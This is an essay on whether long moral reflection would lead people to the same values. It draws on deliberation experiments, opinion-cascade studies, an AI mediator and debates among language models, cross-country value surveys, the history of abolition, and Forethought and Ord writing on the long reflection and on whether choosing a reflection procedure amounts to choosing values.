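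Gronlund, Herne and Setala ran an experiment that separates the effects of a group's membership from those of its discussion rules. They surveyed people about immigration, selected those with permissive or restrictive views, and placed them in like-minded or mixed groups that followed norms of deliberation. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. Good rules and information may therefore prevent polarization among people who initially agree.

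*The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes three randomized experiments by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues. They found that the make-up of a discussion group had little effect on its members' opinions. Group size, the publication of people's survey answers, and whether moderators played an active or a passive role also made no difference. J-PAL concludes that organizers can create conditions in which composition does not matter, although the experiments could not identify which conditions were responsible.

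This is encouraging, but comparing groups cannot show the effect of anything they share. Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing papers and hears the same experts. With other experts, opinion in all the groups might have shifted to a different position. In Dallas, a committee whose members held different views checked the materials for balance, which probably helped on familiar disputes such as immigration. On a question that people have only begun to discuss, such as how much insects matter, nobody knows yet what a balanced set of arguments would contain.

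### Rooms that heard different things

Online platforms let researchers compare far more groups. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed three deliberative polls in which software managed the discussion. Speakers queued for turns of up to 45 seconds. Two of the polls, run with Meta in 2022 and 2023, covered the metaverse and generative AI. They had 7,871 participants, plus control groups that only answered the questionnaires.

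Deliberation narrowed the spread of opinion on some questions and widened it on others. In 2022, deliberators' opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions and less spread out on the other 43. In the control group, opinions became more spread out on only two questions, and only slightly. In 2023, deliberators' opinions became more spread out on 4 of 44 questions. These figures pool all participants, so they don't show whether the remaining disagreement was within rooms or between them.

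Goyal and colleagues also measured how often people changed places. If Anna supports a proposal more than Ben does before the discussion and less than he does afterwards, the pair has switched order. *Kendall's τ* is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group, which means that about 38 and 35 per cent of pairs switched, respectively. The difference is small, but it went the same way on 69 of the 71 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Goyal and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of all moving towards the average. The amount of switching in the control group is at least as striking, because its members only filled in the same questionnaire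 twice.

The third poll comes closest to a test of path dependence. In 2021, 617 people from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed political reform, climate policy and economic reform in 116 rooms. Goyal and colleagues had transcripts, and a language model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2).

Rooms with the same agenda moved in different directions, depending on which opinions people expressed in them. After adjusting for initial opinions, Goyal and colleagues found that one extra point of average support in the discussion was associated with a 1.6-point rise in the room's average rating on a scale from 0 to 10. A room where the statements averaged 1.5 would end up about 0.8 points higher than one where they averaged 1. The association was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes,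 but it did not clearly depend on whether they said anything new.

The transcripts can't prove that the discussion caused the change, because people already persuaded by the briefing papers would also have spoken in favour. But participants who said nothing about a proposal moved in the same direction as their room, by about 1.2 points for each point of support. The speakers probably influenced them, because the platform had assigned people to rooms at random, and there is little reason to expect silent members to have reacted to the briefings in the same way as the strangers who spoke.

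This result is in some tension with Farrar's experiments, but both could be right. Two groups with the same mix of people can still hear different things, depending on who queues to speak.

### The same population in separate worlds

Some researchers have instead created separate populations and let each develop its own early history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts described a website where visitors could listen to songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Some songs very popular in one world were among the least popular in another.

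In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether political opinions could behave in the same way. They randomly assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to ten worlds and asked whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues. The topics included robot lawyers, genetic information, obedience and group loyalty. In eight worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree with it so far, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, every statement appeared in purple, so participants learned nothing about earlier answers.

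In the two independent worlds, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight, they often took opposite sides, but which party took which side varied between worlds. In one world, a majority of Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character while Republicans opposed it, and in four other worlds the parties' positions were reversed. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree changed from one world to another.

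Some of these reversals may be due to chance, on issues where the parties barely differed, but many of the divisions were too large for chance to explain. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the proportions of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement differed by 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 in the independent worlds.

The first ten people to answer in a world had a lasting influence. The party division among them correlated at 0.67 with the division among everyone who answered later. The division in the independent worlds, which reflects how much a statement appeals to each party in its own right, predicted the outcome less well. Macy and colleagues give the correlation as 0.18 in one passage and 0.43 in another.

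This is the clearest evidence of path dependence in group opinion, because the worlds differed only in who belonged to them and who answered first. But participants gave and heard no reasons, and learned only a colour from those who had answered earlier. Macy and colleagues had also chosen issues on which people had few settled opinions.

A second version with 2,310 people suggests that thinking about the issue may weaken the effect. Participants first picked the most plausible of three explanations for their party's position, then competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree, before giving their own opinion. Outcomes became more predictable, and the independent worlds predicted them better than the first ten people did (correlations of 0.69 and 0.42). Macy and colleagues suspect that the explanation task drew people's attention back to the content of the statement.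 Picking an explanation from a list is a step toward deliberation, though a small one.

The differences between worlds might also have faded with time. Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the music data in 2019 and found that the worlds with social influence were converging on the results from visitors who saw only the songs. Macy and colleagues found no such trend in their own data but could not rule out that one would appear if the experiment ran indefinitely.

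Macy and colleagues' design made convergence less likely because participants saw only which party was ahead, so a lone dissenter usually changed nothing that the next person saw. In the music experiment, each download of an unpopular song raised its count a little, which made the next visitor more likely to try it. Macy and colleagues deliberately showed only the leading party, arguing that in ordinary life people can more easily tell which party supports something than by how much. If showing only the leader does make convergence less likely, a group could be more likely to recover from an accidental start when it reports its members' opinions as exact figures, which let small corrections accumulate, than when it uses a label such as "our side's view".

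### An AI that drafts the agreement

One way to prevent early speakers from having too much influence is to use a mediator who reads everyone's views at once. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system for this purpose at Google DeepMind. They called it the *Habermas Machine* after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

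1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a social or political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings, as in an election, to choose one.
4. Members criticize the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

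Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximize the group's approval of its statements. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often converged afterwards, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population produced similar results.

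These figures measure agreement within groups, not whether two similar groups would settle on the same statement. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the system looks for wording that a particular group will approve of, and a group may approve of several conflicting statements. Giovanni, Anna and Ben, for instance, were equally sincere whether they agreed to give 4, 5 or 7 per cent of their income. Reading everyone's opinions at once removes the effect of speaking order, but the mediator still has to pick one of the acceptable statements, and the members may then adopt whichever one it picks.

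Researchers could test this by giving similar groups different drafts with the same predicted approval, then asking members for their own opinions a month later. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2025 follow-up essay, notes that there has been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

### Debates among language models

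Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In *synchronous* debates, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's, and could then revise their own. In *round-robin* debates, two or three models took turns, and the researchers ran every possible order.

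In the synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict at most 3.1 per cent of the time, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs 28 to 41 per cent of the time. So when GPT-4.1 and another model initially disagreed but later reached a consensus, it was nearly always on GPT-4.1's original verdict. The choice of participants could therefore determine the answer, much as Ben moved towards Anna's opinion in the averaging model because she gave her own opinion more weight.

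Taking turns changed which models gave way. In the round-robin debates, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude did, and their verdicts depended heavily on the order of speakers. These experiments isolate the effect of order better than any of the studies of people, because the dilemma and the models stayed the same when the order changed. The results may not hold for newer models, but they show how hard it can be to predict the outcome of a discussion from the character of its participants. GPT-4.1, for example, tended to hold its ground in the synchronous debates but to give way when another model spoke first.

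## Historical moral change and forecasts of convergence

Experiments on discussion rarely last longer than a weekend, but history records centuries of moral change, including changes in people's views on slavery, divorce and the position of women. If these changes had brought separate societies to the same values, that would be some reason to expect a long reflection to do so too. However, societies also change their values for reasons other than reflection, such as getting richer, losing wars or copying their neighbours.

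### Values across countries

The World Values Survey has covered a growing number of countries since 1981. Its best evidence of convergence concerns what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls *emancipative values*, which put individual freedom above obedience and include tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that these values had risen in almost every nation he sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which analysed surveys up to 2008, reports that the rise continued in the next round, from 2011 to 2014.

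Countries can become less alike even when support for a value rises almost everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured the differences between countries using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated the spread of the national averages. The spread grew on 27 questions. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent for euthanasia, mostly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

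Hong Kong and Canada show how both findings can be true. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada. Both became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half. The wider gap could be temporary. When a new opinion spreads, the places that adopt it first pull ahead, and the others may catch up once the opinion has little room left to spread in the leading places.

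Some countries have moved in opposite directions, though. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Jackson and Medvedev found that Asian and African averages had hardly changed. They also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike and the global divergence had slowed. In 33 countries with data for three decades, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. MacAskill (2025) cites the study in *Better Futures* but cautions that any such result depends on which values researchers pick and how they weight them.

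One explanation for the divergence is that wealth gives people more choices, and they choose according to the values they already have. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* offers evidence for this from within China. Rice farming needs more cooperation than wheat farming, and 2020 census data on divorce and living arrangements suggest that family life was more collectivist in the rice-growing provinces. In 1990 the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant, even though far more people farmed then. Reflection might similarly help people develop whatever values they started with. But this is only an analogy, because getting richer doesn't in itself expose people to new arguments.

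Professional philosophers are closer to what defenders of reflection have in mind, because they examine moral arguments for a living and read one another's work. Yet the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 found no majority among them for consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics, the three main families of ethical theory. The surveys probably overstate how much philosophers disagree about what to do, since rival theories often imply the same verdict on a case, and philosophers advance their careers by finding new objections. But philosophers also share a training and a literature that humanity as a whole does not, which may make them agree more than people in general would after reflection.

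### The abolition of slavery

Almost everyone now condemns slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argued that this was not inevitable, though many people assume it was. Much of the research behind his argument came from Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed MacAskill about the book on its podcast.

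Slavery was normal in most of the societies that Brown discusses in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, from ancient Greece onwards. Critics before the 18th century attacked particular practices, as the friar Bartolomé de las Casas did when Spain enslaved Native Americans, but no organized movement tried to end slavery everywhere. Brown attributes the British movement to the American Revolution. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Their quarrel made slavery a political issue, and campaigners, many of them Quakers, took it up in the late 1780s. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire from 1833.

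The slave trade was at its height, not in decline, when the campaign against it began. After 1815 Britain used diplomacy and force to press other countries to follow. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power, and that without that influence slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century. Haiti is an obvious exception, since enslaved people there freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791.

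The best-known argument for the other side is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists turned against slavery once it no longer served them. Brown told 80,000 Hours that most specialists now reject the crudest version of this argument, in which Britain gave up the trade because its Caribbean colonies were in decline. Many economic historians think British slavery would have kept growing. Brown also knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

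Another argument is that education and wealth make people care more about freedom and suffering, which would eventually have undermined slavery. Brown rejects this because the richest European nations of the 18th century were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been. He also rejects the idea that modern economies would have had no use for slaves, since slaves in the past served as officials, soldiers and domestic servants as well as field hands. But he grants that abolitionism and industrialization arose in the same country at about the same time, and that historians have not settled how the two are connected. This overlap is a good reason not to be confident that abolition was a fluke.

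Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was very unlikely, given how the world looked in the 18th century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, however, he claims only that it was not inevitable, and says he is not calling it unlikely. In both interviews he says nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

Even if abolition depended on a political accident, it doesn't follow that reflection about slavery could have led to any conclusion at all. Brown thinks it takes no great insight to see that slavery is wrong, and that many people saw it long before anyone organized against it. He compares them to people today who believe that eating meat is cruel and eat it anyway. If so, the accident determined when people acted on a judgment that many had already reached. Yet Aristotle thought about slavery as carefully as anyone and defended it, and Christian theologians defended it for well over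 a thousand years. The history of abolition therefore doesn't settle whether free and patient reflection always leads people to condemn slavery.

Today's consensus doesn't settle the matter either. Slavery is illegal in every country, but so many governments changed their laws under pressure from Britain or after watching others change theirs that the roughly two hundred bans can't be counted as independent verdicts. Historians have only one world to study, not the ten separate ones that Macy and colleagues could compare, and its societies have influenced one another throughout.

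### Why present agreement might not last

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill forecast what would happen to people's values if humanity survived and developed AI far more capable than people. They think that, even under fairly good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would both come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and want to bring that future about. For an antirealist, the "correct" view is roughly the one she would hold after ideal reflection.

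Rough agreement would not meet their standard. In a companion essay, they argue that the best futures are a narrow target, so two people who agree about nearly everything might each think that the other's ideal future lacks most of what matters.

People of very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to turn people's lives into undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the second might see that as a disaster.

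People also have practical reasons to conform, and they can come to believe what they profess. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

*Better Futures* argues that past moral progress gives little reassurance, because people judge the past by values they inherited from it. It borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends spread out along a beach at sunset each see a line of glints on the water pointing straight at themselves. The spread of liberal values might also have come from a single wave of change that could have gone another way, from the needs of industrial economies, or from the pressure to get along with trading partners. None of these would necessarily continue once machines did most of the work.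 Much past progress also came from people campaigning for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't do.

### What better advice could settle

Highly capable AI advisers could resolve many disagreements. People who argue about euthanasia, for example, may differ only about what would happen if it were legal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to answer such questions, to expose errors of reasoning, and eventually to reason about ethics better than any human. Each person might be able to use billions of simulated reflections, which start from different points and last millions of years each. Even so, people who start with different intuitions and approve of different ways of reflecting could reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. Their advisers might also differ, since developers could train them differently.

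Many people might not want advice based on what they would believe after endless reflection. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A man may suspect that after such reflection he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger, and still buy her a birthday present. Advisers could try to explain how his reflective self had reached its view, but he might lack the concepts to understand them, just as a Sumerian priest would lack the concepts to understand online privacy.

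These are good reasons to doubt that reflection will determine what people do, but they are not evidence that different people's reflective selves would disagree. The same is true of what Moorhouse and MacAskill say about moral realism. They think people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs if there are moral truths, but that the truth may be so far from what people want that they don't act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief necessarily motivates whoever holds it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity; otherwise, they may accept the truth without changing what they do.

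The argument from antirealism concerns where reflection ends. Suppose two people have both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. To converge, they still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experience is best among a vast range that nobody has yet had. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open choices *free parameters*. If no moral truths settle these choices, they see no reason why two people should make all the same ones. Shared human preferences, they argue, are too imprecise to lead both people to the same option among so many.

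People who are not utilitarians have even more to settle, such as how to trade one good against another and whether each good matters less the more of it there is. The reflection procedure has free parameters too, such as the weights that determined what Freivogel's simulated woman thought about the trolley problem.

This is a strong argument against exact convergence, but a much weaker one against convergence on coarser questions, such as whether Giovanni must pull the child out of the water.

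### Reasons to expect more convergence

MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people disagree with him, including people with strongly antirealist views. Some think there would be a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the world, because the ruler would eventually work out what to aim for.

Ordinary experience of reflection gives some support to forecasts of convergence. People who change their moral views after careful thought can often give reasons that their former selves would have found persuasive. If they had to hand someone control of the future, many people would care more about whether that person would try hard to find out what is right than about the person's current opinions. Hardly anyone feels this way about taste in music. But these observations may show only that people who think about ethics share some assumptions and methods, which could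 bring their views closer without leading to full agreement. The shared assumptions could themselves be a product of conformity.

Some past thinkers also anticipated later moral opinion. Jeremy Bentham, born in 1748, called for equal rights for women and an end to slavery, and argued for decriminalizing homosexual acts in an essay he never published. So few people read that essay that it can hardly have caused the later change, which suggests that Bentham and later generations found the same reasons independently. But Immanuel Kant, who was at least as careful a thinker, condemned homosexuality. Selecting past thinkers because they turned out to agree with us can make foresight seem more common than it was.

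Antirealists could also argue that all sentient beings are attracted to some of their experiences and repelled by others, since part of being in pain, for example, is wanting it to stop. Minds of every kind might therefore converge on promoting experiences that attract whoever has them and preventing those that repel. *Better Futures* argues that this reply is interesting but insufficient, because people already value experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as gruelling exercise and sad films.

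Others expect humans to converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either very broad convergence or almost none. They argue that if the target is narrow, human similarity is too weak to guide everyone to it, and anything strong enough to do so, such as the force of the best arguments, would probably guide other minds as well. This argument again depends on the strict standard, because a shared biology could bring humans to agree on coarse questions even if it didn't settle the details.

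In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader questioned whether a near-best future is the right standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a small island that a ship must find. The reader preferred to see society as a ship already at sea, whose crew should improve it so that it keeps drifting towards better waters, even if it never reaches the island. This approach would need far less agreement. Moorhouse wrote in the same discussion that people can coherently want whatever is ultimately valuable and trust future processes to converge on it. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they look, but "not totally doomed". In their essay, he and MacAskill place less hope in convergence than in trade between people whose values still differ.

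### Walking with and without a pull

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people have done very little reflecting so far. They compare reflection to two people walking in straight lines from the same spot. After 10 metres the two are still close, whatever their directions, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. A footnote in *Better Futures* replaces the straight lines with random walks on a plane, though one dimension is enough to see what this model assumes.

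Let *x* and *y* be two people's views on a single question, such as how much an animal's pain matters. Both start at 0. At each step of reflection, each view moves up or down by a random amount with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, independently of the other. Variances of independent steps add up, so after *n* steps:

variance of (x − y) = n + n = 2n

typical gap = √(2n)

The typical gap, measured as the root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap), is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. A hundred times as much reflection makes the typical gap ten times as large, and it keeps growing as reflection continues.

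Now suppose that each step also removes a tenth of a person's distance from some common point, which we can put at 0:

new x = 0.9 × old x + random step

The variance *v* of each view then settles where v = 0.81v + 1, at about 5.3. The typical gap levels off at √(2 × 5.3), or about 3.2. The pull also removes the influence of the starting point. If the two people had begun 100 apart, only about half a unit of that difference would be left after 50 steps. Their views would still keep moving, so they converge to a neighbourhood rather than a single endpoint.

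Other assumptions give other gaps:

| Assumption | Typical gap after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no pull | 14 | 141 |
| Steps correlated at 0.9, no pull | 4.5 | 45 |
| Independent steps, pull of a thousandth | 13 | 32 |
| Independent steps, pull of a tenth | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The second row represents people who mostly hear the same arguments and respond to them in similar ways. They keep drifting apart, but more slowly. After 100 steps they are nearly as close together as people under a strong pull, so a society that shares its books and news could appear to be converging when it isn't.

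In the third row, the pull is so weak that it makes almost no difference after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the gap is less than a quarter of what it would have been without the pull. If humanity is still near the beginning of its reflection, even a pull that will dominate in the long run may not yet have had an effect that historians or survey researchers could detect. In that case, how much people agree or disagree today is weak evidence about whether their views would eventually converge.

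The dispute is therefore over whether such a pull exists, and whether it draws everyone to the same point. Moral truths that people could detect would provide one, and shared biology might provide a weaker one. If each person's starting intuitions and chosen procedure instead pull them towards their own point, two people whose points lie 50 apart will settle about 50 apart, however long they reflect. People could also be pulled towards something not worth following. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn of ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and can't then give them up, and such ideas would bring people together very effectively.

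## Whether choosing the procedure amounts to choosing the values

If careful reflection can end in different values, making any one set permanent seems reckless. Several writers therefore want humanity to secure a good procedure for deciding what to value and leave the decision open. But someone has to choose the procedure, and that choice may determine which values humanity adopts.

### The case for securing a procedure

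Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then hold the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. He compares the first two phases to designing a constitution for humanity. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord as saying that the reflection should look for the true answer if morality has one, and otherwise for the answer people would converge on under an ideal process. If they wouldn't converge, he wants the best conciliation between the remaining views. In a note, he discusses deals that would give different worldviews different galaxies.

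In early interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020), William MacAskill argues that people as intelligent and morally serious as Aristotle have defended slavery, so we are probably making mistakes just as bad. He would therefore lock in as little as possible, not even a single method of moral inquiry. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it.

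Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, introduces a broader idea, of which the long reflection is one version. A society has reached *viatopia* if it is well placed to achieve something close to the best possible future, even though nobody in it yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. A society in this position might have wealth, knowledge, peace, trade and safety from catastrophe, which are useful for almost any goal. It would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect, and organize debate so that better arguments win. It would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

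In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill accepted a comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, where about 40 people debated for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. He described this as partly "locking in a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself". The delegates could instead have given one family absolute power, which would have left much less room for later change.

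Leaving outcomes open might also make AI development safer. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes MacAskill's argument that people would feel less pressure to build powerful AI first if they knew nobody would lock in their own values. They would then have less reason to neglect precautions or use military force.

Neither Ord nor MacAskill insists that a procedure should last forever. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, and Ord prefers commitments that are very hard to overturn, like those in constitutions, to strictly permanent ones. But a temporary procedure can still have permanent effects if it influences what humanity concludes. For example, humanity might reflect for a thousand years and then settle other galaxies in line with its conclusions.

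### Hanson's criticism of the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, doubts that humanity could put off irreversible choices for so long. Ordinary decisions by many people add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks this coordination would amount to a world government.

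Ord would delay only bold and potentially irreversible actions, such as some ways of redesigning human biology, until people were confident about the broad shape of what they wanted. He hopes a bare minimum of binding international rules would keep humanity safe. Delaying only these actions answers Hanson's objection to stopping all lasting change, but someone would still have to decide which changes are too serious to allow.

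Hanson's other objection is more relevant to whether a procedure can be neutral. He argues that people who lived for centuries in a static world of discussion would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. The long reflection would then have changed their values through the way of life it imposed, regardless of the arguments they heard. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever by vetoing every proposal to stop.

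A review of Ord's *The Precipice* observes that even if complete consensus is out of reach, humanity could work out how much consensus is enough. That threshold is another part of the procedure that has to be chosen. A low threshold would let a majority impose its conclusions, while a high one would let a minority prolong the reflection indefinitely.

### The argument against procedures

The worry that choosing a procedure amounts to choosing values can be set out in four steps:

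1. Reasonable reflection procedures, applied to the same people, end in different values.
2. Nothing neutral between those values singles out one procedure as the right one.
3. So whoever fixes the procedure settles the values.
4. So making a procedure permanent has no advantage over making an outcome permanent.

The first step concerns whether different procedures converge, and there is little direct evidence about that. Freivogel's simulated woman reversed her verdict on the trolley problem when he changed the weights in her scoring rule, but nobody has compared two procedures that real people followed for years. The step is plausible for detailed questions, such as which experiences are best, but much less plausible for whether to save a drowning child. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he is very uncertain even about how far people would converge. He can imagine large parts of humanity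 reaching the same view, but also eight billion people reaching quite different ones.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because procedures can end in different values even when the choice between them has little effect on which values result. Suppose that procedures A and B can each end in either of two sets of values, X and Y. If A ends in X on 90 per cent of runs and B on 20 per cent, picking A over B raises the chance of X by 70 percentage points, so it is largely a choice of values. If the figures are 55 and 50 per cent, picking A raises the chance of X by only 5 points.

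| What someone chooses between | Chance of X | How much the choice matters | Chance that two runs of the same procedure disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed outcomes, X and Y | 100% or 0% | 100 points | 0% |
| Procedures that differ greatly | 90% or 20% | 70 points | 18% or 32% |
| Procedures that are nearly alike | 55% or 50% | 5 points | about 50% |

Path dependence, shown in the last column, is greatest where the choice of procedure matters least, because the result of each procedure is then close to a coin toss. Evidence that reflection is path dependent therefore doesn't show that choosing a procedure amounts to choosing values, and it may instead show that nobody chooses them.

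When there are more than two possible endpoints, the distance that Blackwell and Dubins used to compare two people's beliefs can also measure how much the choice between A and B matters. The distance is 0 if A and B give every endpoint the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible endpoint in common.

Whether something counts as chance also depends on how much the procedure specifies. The share of income that Giovanni, Anna and Ben agreed to give depended on who spoke last. The result is partly luck if they draw lots for the speaking order, but if a rule requires the oldest person to speak last, whoever wrote the rule has chosen the share.

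### Looking for a neutral procedure

Some features of a procedure seem desirable whatever one values. MacAskill's early list included higher intelligence, more factual knowledge, more empathy, more time and better cooperation. Knowledge comes closest to being neutral, since even a sadist needs facts to get what he wants. Empathy is more controversial because it might make people less willing to punish, and someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer could call that a distortion. Similarly, to organize a debate so that better arguments win, people need some standard for what makes an argument better.

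Openness to new moral ideas isn't neutral either. Prospect supports MacAskill's emphasis on "meta-values", which are broad dispositions such as reason, empathy and a sense of moral exploration. But in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill lists "exploratory or rigid" alongside "benevolent or sadistic" among the values that might govern the future. Schliesser objects that preserving a variety of values for the sake of exploration is different from accepting deep disagreement, which would also mean tolerating people who are closed-minded or averse to moral risk. Some religious believers, for example, would think it wrong even to consider giving up their faith.

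*Reading List Preview* raises a related concern about who would take part. The people most likely to join a long reflection are those who already enjoy reflecting. They might conclude that people who disagree with them just haven't thought enough, and then lose sympathy for those people. The participants' values would win partly because the procedure favored a trait they already had.

Choosing a procedure at random would not solve the problem. If a fair coin decides between A and B in the 90 and 20 per cent example, the chance of X is 55 per cent. Adding a third procedure almost the same as B, with all three equally likely to be chosen, lowers that chance to 43 per cent. Whoever draws up the list of candidates therefore influences the result.

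No neutral standard seems to single out one procedure, especially since a person's choice of idealization may depend on the values in question. But people with very different values can still agree to rule out bribery, brainwashing and false information, which leaves fewer procedures to choose from. If the remaining procedures usually lead to the same values, it matters little that nobody can justify choosing one over the rest.

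### Choosing without foreseeing the result

Someone who can't tell where a procedure will lead isn't choosing its result in the ordinary sense. The delegates who designed the US Constitution, for example, could not have known what Americans would think about divorce two centuries later. A person who picks procedure A without knowing that it favours X can't be accused of imposing X on everyone else.

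Not knowing where a procedure leads is a good defence for the person who chooses it, but it does little to help the people who have to live with the result. If procedure A leads to X nine times out of ten, choosing A has the same effect whether or not anyone knew this. One reason for leaving outcomes open was to avoid entrenching mistaken values, which people can also do by accident.

Advanced AI could weaken even the chooser's defence. Some effects of procedures are already predictable. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, reasoning behind a veil of ignorance moved people towards utilitarian choices. An AI that could estimate such effects over long periods might find a gap between A and B as large as that between 90 and 20 per cent. Anyone who then picked A would know roughly what they were choosing.

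More precise forecasts would let people choose among the outcomes that path dependence makes possible, even where procedures are nearly alike. Suppose that procedures A and B each end in either X or Y, that A has a 55 per cent chance of ending in X and B a 50 per cent chance, and that their results are independent. An AI accurately predicts how each would end if people started it tomorrow. Someone who wants X can then pick a procedure that would lead there, unless both would end in Y, so their chance of success rises from 55 to 77.5 per cent. With ten independent procedures, each with a 50 per cent chance of X, it would be 99.9 per cent.

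Forecasts this good may be impossible. The AI would have to anticipate arguments nobody has thought of, including those from later, more capable AI systems. It might be able to do this only by carrying out much of the reflection itself. Small accidents, such as who speaks first, could also make individual runs unpredictable while leaving the overall percentages fairly easy to estimate.

Even rough forecasts would make it harder to agree on a procedure. If everyone could see them, supporters of X would campaign for A and supporters of Y for B, and the dispute over procedures would become a dispute over values. If only one company or government had them, it could propose a procedure that looked fair while hiding its likely result. In either case, a promise to leave values open would no longer reassure rivals, and the race that MacAskill hoped to prevent could start again.

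### Avoiding the worst outcomes

The choice of procedure would matter less if every reasonable one avoided disaster. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, Ord says humanity doesn't yet need to know which worlds would be best and only has to avoid those that are "clearly among the worst".

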